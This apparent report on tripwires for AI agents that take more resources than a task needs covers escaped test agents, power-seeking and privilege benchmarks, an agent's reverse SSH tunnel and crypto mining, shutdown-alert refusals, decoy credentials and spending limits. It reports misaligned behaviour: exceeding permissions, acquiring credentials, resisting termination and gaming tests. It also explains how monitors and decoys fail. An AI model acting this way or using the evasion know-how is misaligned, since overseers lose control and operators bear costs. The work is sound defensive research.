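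An earlier trigger also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. The response on 5 July was fairly thorough, but agents got out again by another route within three days. If OpenAI had detected the internet connection on 8 July and closed only that route, the agents might have found a third. The lead times in the tables show how long somebody would have had to act. Estimating the benefit would also require assumptions about what they would have done.

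OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is earlier than a trigger on the 14 user credentials would have fired, but later than a trigger on internet access could have, unless "more than a day" means more than three days. If OpenAI tested this claim, it did so on an incident it already understood, and the report gives no figure for how often the same monitor would have paged people about runs that came to nothing. The staff on call on 27 June had also been told about the agents' behaviour, and they let the run continue.

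### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

The missing safeguards make these incidents a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and Anthropic's models ran without its usual filters and monitoring. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI gave its models the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get, and their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

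The tasks pushed agents towards unusual methods. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits, although agents also overstepped those limits in runs where the instructions were correct. Operators could therefore watch for acquisitions more closely once an agent has been stuck for a while.

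A hacking test affects lead time in two opposite ways. It makes suspicious behaviour look normal, as it did on 27 June, so people may respond more slowly than they would if an office assistant started probing the network. But an agent in a test also has very few legitimate reasons to want money, an outside account or somebody else's password, so those acquisitions stand out. An assistant that books travel or manages software for a company may need all three in a normal week. It will often also have internet access and working credentials before it starts, so the 32 hours that OpenAI's agents needed to get from an internet connection to somebody else's machine would begin when the task does.

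## How often AI systems acquire more than a task needs

If an agent spends money and opens accounts as part of its ordinary work, a rule that flags those actions will fire all the time. To decide whether the alerts are worth reading, the operator needs to know how often the agent takes more than its task needs.

Researchers have measured both models' ability to acquire a resource when told to and their propensity to do so unasked. Ability doesn't show how often a model will try, since a model that could easily rent a server may never attempt it, and a less capable one may try often and fail. Only propensity gives a tripwire's base rate, which is the share of all runs in which the behaviour the rule is meant to detect actually occurs.

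### What models can get when told to

The best-known story is about ability, although people often tell it as if it were about propensity. In a 2023 test by ARC Evals, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, but the testers devised the plan. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the prompt told the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it.

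The model had no browser yet, so a researcher typed and clicked on its instructions. When it met another CAPTCHA, it proposed passing it to another copy of itself, and the researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve it. The model made up the lie about a vision impairment itself, though it was already using the false name. It never got into the 2Captcha account, because the last puzzle timed out before it could submit the worker's answer. So a 2023 model could get human help when its testers told it to and gave it a good deal of assistance. The episode doesn't show how often models hire people unasked.

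AISI has since measured this sort of ability more systematically with RepliBench (2025), which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services make on new customers and buying compute from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% across 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models were above 60%.

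The 60% figure covers more than acquiring compute. Those 11 evaluations also test obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying them onto new machines and keeping access afterwards. The top models did best at obtaining compute and money and struggled with the later steps. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions.

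In a later study of self-replication through hacking, success on the whole sequence of steps rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The study used a different test from RepliBench, so these figures don't extend the RepliBench trend.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't mean that a model would try to copy itself spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying. Greater ability makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but an operator can't use it to predict how many attempts to expect.

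### An agent in charge of a Linux machine

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) aimed to measure models' propensity to seek power. They made each model the administrator of a Linux machine in an isolated environment and gave it maintenance work under least privilege. In the main experiment, no model received instructions to seek power.

On each turn, the model returns a command, its thoughts and a flag for whether it has finished. A session has 10 tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns each. The model can see the names of the upcoming tasks and the results of automated tests on its work.

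The researchers chose tasks that a model can complete by harmless means but where extra power might look useful. In one, the model sets up a remote login service to accept only cryptographic keys. If the model also adds its own key to the root account, which has full control of the machine, it gives itself a permanent way back in. In another, the model creates a read-only user for an auditor, and the warning sign is a change that also gives the model root access without a password.

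SysAdmin defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". It divides power-seeking into five categories: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. Resource acquisition covers hoarding, scanning the network and collecting unneeded data. IST also counts gaining higher permissions as resource acquisition, but SysAdmin puts that under increased autonomy.

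Each of the seven models worked under four conditions, with 10 sessions of 10 tasks in each, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The baseline prompt applied no special pressure. The other three prompts included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, or both.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models under test, judged all the records, including its own, and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human annotators agreed with 40 of the flags and rejected 11. The researchers then corrected the judge's rate with this formula:

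θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of tasks the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks it cleared, and q₁ is the share of real cases it caught. Across all tasks, p is 51/2,800 and q₀ is 2,749/2,760. The researchers set q₁ to 1, which gives a corrected rate of 1.43%, or 40 tasks in 2,800.

The table shows how much the models differed. The last two columns are the judge's average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

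| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Resource acquisition | Resistance to a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.008 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.005 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.008 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.001 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 mini has by far the highest score for resource acquisition but almost the lowest rate of power-seeking, presumably because most of its individual scores were too low to be flagged. An operator estimating a base rate for an acquisition tripwire would rank the models differently depending on which of the two measures they used.

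The judge flagged 1.00% of tasks when the prompt contained only a threat of termination, compared with 2.00% in the baseline and 2.14% in each of the other two conditions. That is seven flags against 14 or 15, so chance may explain the difference.

Task length made more of a difference. Models showed power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks they finished within five. This pattern held within Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not within four of the other models. Grok 4 Fast showed the least power-seeking, partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It completed no more than 43% of tasks in any condition.

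The rate also looks lower per task than per session, and the session rate matters because a tripwire that pauses an agent interrupts a session. If each of the 40 confirmed cases occurred in a different session, 14% of the 280 sessions contained a case.

The rate might also be too low because the judge missed some cases. The annotators first checked 51 of the unflagged tasks and agreed with the judge on all of them. They then sampled more, still found no errors, and assumed that the judge was right about all 2,749. But finding no errors in 51 tasks only gives a 95% upper bound of 5.7%, so the judge could have missed more than 150 cases among the unflagged tasks. The later checks should lower that bound, though the paper doesn't say how many there were.

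In a separate check, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and keep running despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore detect blatant cases, though subtle ones are harder to detect.

Azarm and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also note that they used a single judge, ran the same tasks in the same order, and left each model at its provider's default reasoning level. All the work was Linux administration over fairly short periods, so they don't claim the results hold for other domains or for agents that run for weeks.

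### What counts as more than necessary

The paper restates its definition of power-seeking in a way that changes it. In the restated version, a system seeks power when it performs actions "orthogonal" to the goal that a human specified, which roughly means actions that do nothing to advance that goal. This definition seems both too broad and too narrow.

The corrected rate is too broad because it includes a lot of useless behaviour that has nothing to do with power. After finishing a task, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed the next one from the names in the queue and started on it. In one session it invented a data-processing job and installed two programs for it. The researchers regard much of this as hallucination, but the rate still includes it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the total. The other six models average about 0.7%. Inventing jobs isn't evidence that agents tend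 to gather power, though an operator might well want an alert when it happens.

The definition is too narrow because instrumental convergence predicts acquisitions that help with the goal. In the failing-test example, the agent looks for a cloud key to get the test running, which is what the engineer wanted, so the search isn't orthogonal to the goal. The search might not count under the paper's first definition either. If the test can't run without a larger machine, then acquiring one is "necessary for the assigned task", even though nobody allowed it. An agent can meet either standard, necessity or permission, while failing the other.

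The scoring rules also exclude some acquisitions from the rate, partly because the judge assigns each incident to only one category. In one case, GPT-5.2 couldn't get a test to pass because a website had changed, so it set up a local web server with the old page and redirected the site's address to it. The judge noted the use of resources but scored the incident only as specification gaming (satisfying a test without doing what the test is for). The researchers had also tuned their judges to ignore needless use of administrator commands where this was standard practice, and they suggest that future work could include it as an upper bound.

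The largest omission from the power-seeking rate is refusals to shut down. During some sessions, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct verification code, ordering the model to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts, arguing that they were social engineering. The definition of power-seeking mentions resisting termination, but the researchers score these refusals separately. There is a case for this, since an agent that ignores suspicious messages is often behaving well, but including the refusals would change the rate greatly.

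### Choosing the stronger tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this ambiguity in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* by deciding in advance how much access is enough for each task. Each of their 544 scenarios gives an agent six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six can do the task alone. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open emails and files. Two models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient.

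A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent picks a tool while a sufficient tool with lower privileges is still untried. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error, and let the agent continue for up to five turns.

Six of the 11 models used a broad tool needlessly in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The most common excesses were using administrator-level authority and bypassing a safety check. Models used broad tools much more often after narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

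That adds up to almost 10% for GPT-5.2, compared with 1.5% on SysAdmin. The model is the same, so the difference comes from the situation and from what the researchers counted. Yang and colleagues' agents were allowed to use all six tools, so an authorisation check would not flag a violation. A rule on high privileges would still be triggered, but somebody would have to decide whether the agent's choice was reasonable, since a person in a hurry might well have used the administrator tool too after two failed attempts.

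These rates can also change when a developer retrains a model. Yang and colleagues found that prompt instructions gave limited protection once tools started failing, but that further training substantially reduced needless use of broad tools.

### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

The ROME case, unlike these experiments, was discovered by accident. ROME is an agent model built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about training methods but briefly describes a security incident.

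Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from servers where a team was training an AI agent. They included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. According to the model's logs, the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic.

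In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. Because this connection starts from inside, it can get around a firewall that blocks incoming traffic and give an outsider access to the machine. The team also reports unauthorised mining on the GPUs provided for training. No prompt had asked for tunnelling or mining, and the tasks didn't require either.

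The account includes none of the agent's reasoning or commands. Its only explanation is that the behaviours "emerged as instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful runs. The paper also doesn't report how many episodes were affected, so the rate can't be calculated. It may have been tiny, since ROME trained on more than a million trajectories.

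News coverage offered different explanations for the agent's crypto mining. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) says the agent "went rogue" and started a side hustle, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with convergent instrumental goals. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the agent did not consciously decide to mine and describes the mining as a way to get a high reward, but says the trigger is unclear. It also says the behaviour did not appear in training, although the alerts came from training servers.

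A LessWrong post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, goes further and claims the agent concluded that money would help with its task. Commenters pointed out that the paper doesn't say the agent concluded this, and that "instrumental side effects" may just mean by-products. One also doubted that the agent was ROME. The incident appears in the part of the paper about preparing data, where stronger models solve tasks to produce examples for ROME, so one of those models may have been responsible.

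Another commenter relayed a statement from the social network X, attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, the model was asked to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process, all inside an isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the outside address and diverted GPUs described in the paper, and the statement may not be genuine. If it is accurate, the mining was a misguided way of doing the task, and the case is poor evidence that agents seek money.

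The firewall would have raised an alert under any of these explanations, but the base rate depends on which one a reviewer believes. The reviewer would record a real acquisition of compute if they believed the developers' paper, but might record a false alarm if they believed the statement on X.

### From tests to ordinary use

These rates need adjusting before they are used in a calculation for an office assistant. SysAdmin's tasks contained deliberate temptations, and Yang and colleagues' tools were designed to break, which probably pushed the rates up. But an isolated Linux machine offers much less to take than a company network, and an agent has little time to accumulate anything in a session of 10 short tasks. SysAdmin also tested models older than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which acquired accounts and credentials in the incidents of summer 2026.

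A model may also recognise a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for deliberate underperformance and found none, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. Azarm and colleagues made their environment realistic and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised the test, though this search would miss a model that noticed without writing it down.

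A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than usual, so test rates could be too low or too high. In the Mythos 5 case, the model justified going ahead by deciding that its surroundings were staged, so it might be more careful with real customers. The software around a model also matters. The effect that OpenAI measured with its customers' setup was far larger than most of the differences between models on SysAdmin.

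Both benchmarks found large differences between models. They also found more overreach when the work went badly, which fits what agents did with ExploitGym's unsolved tasks. An operator could reasonably expect these patterns in ordinary use, but the percentages probably carry over less well. Operators should also be wary of applying a rate measured on one model to its successor.

To measure how often its agents acquire more than a task needs, an operator would have to sample its own sessions. Public reports can show that agents overreach in everyday use, but they leave out the uneventful sessions needed to calculate a rate. Reviewers could randomly sample ordinary sessions and record each acquisition that the task didn't need and, separately, each one that nobody had permitted. If they read 300 sessions and found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it was below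 one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions with no cases. Few companies could read that many by hand, so most would need an automated judge and would have to check many of the sessions it cleared.

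## Where to set the threshold and how many false alarms it brings

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, and in 10 of them the agent is preparing something outside its authorised scope. A trigger that catches 90% of the bad runs and fires wrongly on 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms and only 9 true ones. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, the company would spend almost 19 hours of staff time for each bad run it found.

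The general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, t is the share of bad runs that set off the trigger, and f is the share of harmless runs that do. When b is very small, the share of alarms that are true depends mostly on f. Raising t from 90% to 100% would add one true alarm, while lowering f from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 990 false ones, leaving 10 false alarms and 9 true.

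Such a low f is hard to confirm, because showing it takes about as many clean runs as showing an equally low base rate. It also matters whether the rate is per action or per run. If a monitor judges each action separately and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless actions, a harmless run of 200 actions has about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, so 100,000 such runs would bring about 2,000 false alarms.

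The base rate in this example is invented but plausible. The six break-ins that Anthropic found among its old evaluation runs come to about 4 in 100,000, though those runs were hacking tests and the count leaves out preparations. SysAdmin's rate of power-seeking was far higher, at about 1.4% of tasks. If an operator wants an alarm for every overreach of that sort, the same trigger would raise roughly 1,290 true alarms and 990 false ones in 100,000 tasks. The trigger could therefore be quite good at finding agents that overreach in this way, even though it is nearly useless for finding planned break-ins.

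### When two signals fail together

Requiring two signals to fire before raising an alarm seems like an easy way to cut false alarms. Suppose each signal catches 90% of bad runs and fires on 1% of harmless ones. If the two are independent, both fire on 81% of bad runs and 0.01% of harmless ones. With 10 bad runs among 100,000, that gives about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones.

Independence means that when one signal fires on a harmless run, the other is no more likely to fire than usual. This rarely holds, because the same unusual task tends to set off both. An agent setting up a new cloud service, for example, may have good reason to look for keys and to open accounts. Suppose that 2% of harmless runs are tasks like this, that each signal fires on half of them, and that both fire on a quarter of them. If neither signal ever fires on other harmless runs, each still has a false-alarm rate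 of 1%, but both fire on 0.5% of harmless runs, which makes about 500 false alarms instead of 10.

Two monitors that read the same transcript can also make the same mistake, especially if they use the same model. A network log and a monitor of the agent's reasoning are less likely to fail together, although a badly stuck agent might set off both. An operator can test for this by measuring what share of the harmless runs that set off one signal also set off the other. If that share is close to 1%, the signals are nearly independent. In the cloud example, it would be 50%.

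Firing on either signal has the opposite effect. If the signals are independent, this rule would catch 9.9 of the 10 bad runs on average but raise almost 2,000 false alarms. An operator who scores each run with and without its chain of thought and responds to the higher score is using a rule of this type, and so needs a stricter threshold for each score.

### Five kinds of threshold

The table shows how five kinds of rule apply to the agent's three steps in the failing test: the request for a larger machine, the key search and the new account.

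| Kind of threshold | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | More than $20 of compute in one run | The rented machine, once it has cost $20 | The key search, which costs nothing, and a free trial |
| Departure from usual behaviour | Any step that agents on this project have not taken before | The key search and the new account | Both, if earlier agents did the same and nobody objected |
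| Running total | Three attempts to get something in one run | The new account, as the third attempt | An agent that opens the account immediately |
| Combination of signals | A new account, plus reasoning about outlasting a shutdown | The agent that writes that it wants a machine nobody can stop | The agent that mentions only the test |
| Decoy | A fake cloud key in the project's files | The key search, if the agent tries the key | An agent that never looks for a key |

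A fixed amount is easy to explain and check, and it works well when the task has an obvious ceiling. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an agent that was assigned to scan a hobbyist computer network and had full access to its operator's account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It started five machines with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly duplicated the whole setup. The hobbyists estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job, so almost any limit on machine size would have triggered an alarm at the first machine. The amount can also be zero, as in a rule against opening any new outside account, which would catch the failing-test agent even if the account were free.

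Rules that flag departures from an agent's usual behaviour can be set without knowing the right limit. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants, recommends watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as reading a database and immediately contacting an outside service, and for sudden jumps in the amount of text an agent reads or writes. These rules require a record of normal behaviour. A new agent doesn't have one, and an existing record may not fit once the agent's model is replaced.

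A tripwire's results also depend on what the operator compares. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test in which Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it a token for their own GitHub repository. The assistant copied sensitive internal code there. A rule that compared site names would not have flagged this, since GitHub was an approved site, but a rule that compared accounts would have flagged one that the assistant had never used.

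A running total catches an agent that takes a little at a time. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from OWASP, a software security organisation, in which the cost per turn of a session rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100 because the model has to process a longer history each time. No single request exceeds its budget, but if the cost rises steadily, the session costs about $25, and a dozen such sessions cost about $300.

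The security company Forcepoint simulated a related problem, in which a poisoned source keeps giving a research agent more topics to follow up. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls before the simulation stopped it. With a call budget, a limit on how deep it could go and an automatic stop, it made one. This shows that a counter can stop a runaway agent, but one call may be too few for legitimate research. Forcepoint's article gives no false-alarm rate.

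A threshold on totals doesn't help when the act that signals trouble is small and happens once. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal group that collected keys to AI services from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. An alert on a key's first use from an unfamiliar address might have caught these tests, which a threshold on their total would probably have missed.

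Combining signals of different kinds cuts false alarms but usually delays the alarm until the last signal arrives. The failing-test agent could already be using its outside machine by the time a monitor finds an incriminating sentence, and the agent might never write one.

### Decoys

A decoy credential, often called a honeytoken or canary, is a fake key or password with no legitimate use. An operator plants it where an agent might look and gets an alert if the agent touches it. In theory, it causes almost no false alarms, because no honest user needs it. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making decoys more convincing, calls any interaction with a genuine decoy an unambiguous policy violation. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post by a network security engineer, puts the false-alarm rate for such traps near zero.

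That reasoning was developed for human intruders and may not apply to agents. The blog post itself mentions that a well-behaved agent may read credential files while gathering context, or decide that a key it found is relevant to the task. A colleague on a shared machine may also use the decoy by mistake.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on agents in a small laboratory. The target was a mock database whose records an agent could export with the right key. In the first study, a debugging page leaked a real key, and the decoys were in other places, such as a backup file. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored the decoys in both sessions that had them. It read the real key and exported the records in six web requests.

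The second study put the decoy where the leak had been. It used a smaller model and compared three conditions, with 20 sessions in each:

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging page leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Debugging page removed | 0 | 0 |
| Debugging page serves a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

All of the prevention came from removing the real key. The decoy added an alarm, which worked in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent tried an unrecognised key and then ran out of turns. The instructions had told the agent where to look, so the 19-in-20 rate is probably higher than an operator would see with an agent that had to find the decoy itself.

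Ghifiardi also ran tests in which several agents attacked at once while one legitimate agent worked beside them. In one test, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page and used the "leaked" key instead, so the system cut it off. In another, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. One researcher ran these tests with small models, and two agents are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. But the first test contradicts the premise that legitimate agents never touch a decoy. If 1% of harmless agents try whatever key they come across, a decoy produces the same 1,000 false alarms as any other trigger with that rate.

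Whether these are false alarms depends on what the rule is for. An agent that ignores its own key and uses one it found has exceeded its authority. Many operators would want to know about that, but they would be wrong to conclude that the agent was preparing an attack.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a decoy detects an agent looking for keys. If there are m real credentials and k decoys, and the agent picks one at random, then:

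chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy the agent has taken. With four real keys, four decoys and β at 10%, the operator catches the agent 45% of the time. In the failing test the project contains no real cloud key, so one decoy would raise this to 90%, as long as the agent looks for a key and takes the one it finds. The formula assumes that the agent can't tell real keys from decoys and chooses at random, but Ghifiardi's first agent took the key that was on its way to the records.

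A capable agent may also recognise a decoy. *PHANTOM* notes that a decoy made from a template can have the right format but lack the organisation's naming habits and other details of its real credentials. The decoys in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) all begin with the word "CANARY", which a language model could easily understand, though an agent supposedly can't tell them from real values by their form. Some human intruders avoid decoys too. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023), web decoys detected 67% of 150 participants, with few false alarms.

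An operator can also choose which kind of contact with a decoy triggers an alarm. An alarm on reading the file comes early, but it fires on every agent that scans the folder. The paper on claw-like agents counts a decoy only if it appears in one of nine output channels where the agent isn't authorised to put it. This avoids an alarm when an agent reads the file and does nothing with it, but a real secret would already be leaking when the alarm fired. For the failing test, alerting on the first attempt to log in with the key seems a sensible compromise. Both the overeager agent and the one that wants a hidden machine would probably try the key before opening an outside account.

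### Spending faster than the bill

Mandiant reports that an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside software in less than an hour. This cost about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted the company's business transactions. At that pace, more than $800 a minute, a spending limit can contain the loss only if its spending data is updated quickly.

Cloud billing data arrives late. AWS updates the data in its budgeting tool up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that their costs may pass a threshold before the alert reaches them. InfoQ puts the delay in billing data at up to 24 hours. In the network-scanning case, the operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to a credit card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Criminals with stolen keys can spend even faster. Help Net Security describes more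 than 500,000 calls to AI models that cost the victim nearly a million dollars in under eight hours, so all of them could fall between two updates.

The amount at risk is therefore roughly:

loss = threshold + rate of spending × (delay in the data + delay in the response)

Suppose the accounting agent's company had set an alert at $100. With billing data eight hours old, the agent could have spent about $400,000 before anyone was alerted. As InfoQ explains, AWS logs a request to start a machine or call a model within minutes, long before its cost appears in the bill. If the log entry took 5 minutes to appear and a person took another 30 to react, the loss would still be about $29,000. A counter that checks the total before each call and stops the agent automatically would limit the loss to about $100.

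So a spending trigger should count calls, machines or estimated cost as the agent acts, with the bill used only as a later check. The threshold can also be a rate of calls. The accounting agent made over four calls a second, which an operator could have spotted within the first minute without knowing any prices.

The accounting agent in the loop was spending through access it already had. No attacker was involved, and nothing suggests that the agent was preparing anything. A trigger on spending can't distinguish this loop from an agent buying compute for its own purposes, but the operator should stop the spending in either case. The difference matters in the later review, because a reviewer who records every runaway loop as an attempt to acquire resources will overestimate how common such attempts are and may tune the other rules badly.

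### What happened when banks had to report cash

American banks have used thresholds of this kind for over fifty years. Under rules that followed the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, even if it suspects nothing wrong. Several smaller deposits on the same day count together, so the rule combines a fixed amount with a running total.

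The threshold is public, so people who wanted to avoid a report made smaller deposits on different days or sent helpers. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split sums to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. A shopkeeper who banks $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop takes commits no offence, so a prosecutor has to prove why a customer chose the amount. Since then, enforcing the fixed threshold has also required judging intent.

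Banks must also file a suspicious activity report if they suspect that a transaction, usually of $5,000 or more, involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. Staff compare the payment with the customer's usual business, and the bank doesn't need proof.

Under these two rules, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, received about 20 million cash reports and more than 4 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about one in twenty of the cash reports filed over a decade.

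The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their alerts in 2017. That year they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of those reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The survey probably understates the value of the reports, because the banks would like to file fewer and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Even so, most of the work at each stage had no visible result. The banks also had far more staff to review alerts than most companies have to watch agents.

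The cash rule also shows how a fixed threshold can become outdated. The government left it at $10,000 for decades while prices rose more than sevenfold, so the rule came to cover many ordinary transactions that would once have fallen below the threshold. A limit on an agent's spending would likewise flag more ordinary spending if the agent's normal workload grew and nobody revised the limit.

Splitting a large request to stay under the threshold is easier for an agent than for a bank customer, because the agent can spread the pieces over many calls or copies of itself without recruiting anyone. Training a model in an environment that stops every purchase above $50 may accidentally reward purchases of $49. The threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, so the operator would need to keep a running total for everything that works on the same task, including any agents that the first one starts.

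The comparison fails in other ways too. Cash can be added up, but keys, accounts and machines have no common unit, and a single administrator's key may be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones. Banks also generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity, because the reports are mainly meant to help later investigations. An agent could finish its work several hundred times over in that time. But an operator can see far more than a bank can, since it can replay the agent's whole run and read any chain of thought. It can also hold a request for a few minutes without breaking a promise to a customer.

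### IST's warning levels

With this many false alarms, most alerts can justify only a mild response. One way to organise responses is a scale of levels, such as the one Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose for loss of control over AI. The full schema has six levels, but the report's summary and a later IST article refer to five warning levels, most likely because Level 0 stands for normal operation.

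| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or more frequent and sophisticated behaviour |
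| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or autonomous operation that undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and harm occurs on a large scale, or a system has pursued misaligned aims with effects that spread through other systems |

In August 2026, IST rated the recently disclosed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from testing into real systems and because all the cases shared one indicator, unauthorized resource acquisition.

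The rating is hard to reconcile with the schema. IST itself found three indicators in AISI's worst run: unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. On the most natural reading, two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3. Three in a single case is one criterion for Level 4, along with widespread incidents, concealment and harm, but the schema doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all of them. If it must, the AISI run does not reach Level 4, because AISI found no resulting harm. Somebody could also argue for Level 1, because all the incidents began in controlled evaluations. When a tripwire combines signals, an operator can avoid this ambiguity by stating whether the rule requires all of them or any one.

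The schema rates how serious AI risk is in general and leaves others to decide how to respond, so an operator can't use it to decide what to do about a single run. The paper recommends agreeing on response protocols before a threshold is crossed. It warns that at the critical levels, AI systems may act too fast for people to contain them after detection.

### Matching the response to the signal

For a single run, the operator can compare the cost of a false alarm with the harm that the response would prevent. If p is the chance that an alarm is true, C is the cost of responding to a false one, and H is the harm prevented in a true one, the response is worthwhile when:

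p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that H is $50,000. The table uses invented costs for three responses.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Smallest chance of a true alarm that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the log | $10 | 0.02% |
| The agent pauses for an hour | $100 | 0.2% |
| The operator ends the run and replaces every credential it could reach | $2,000 | 3.8% |

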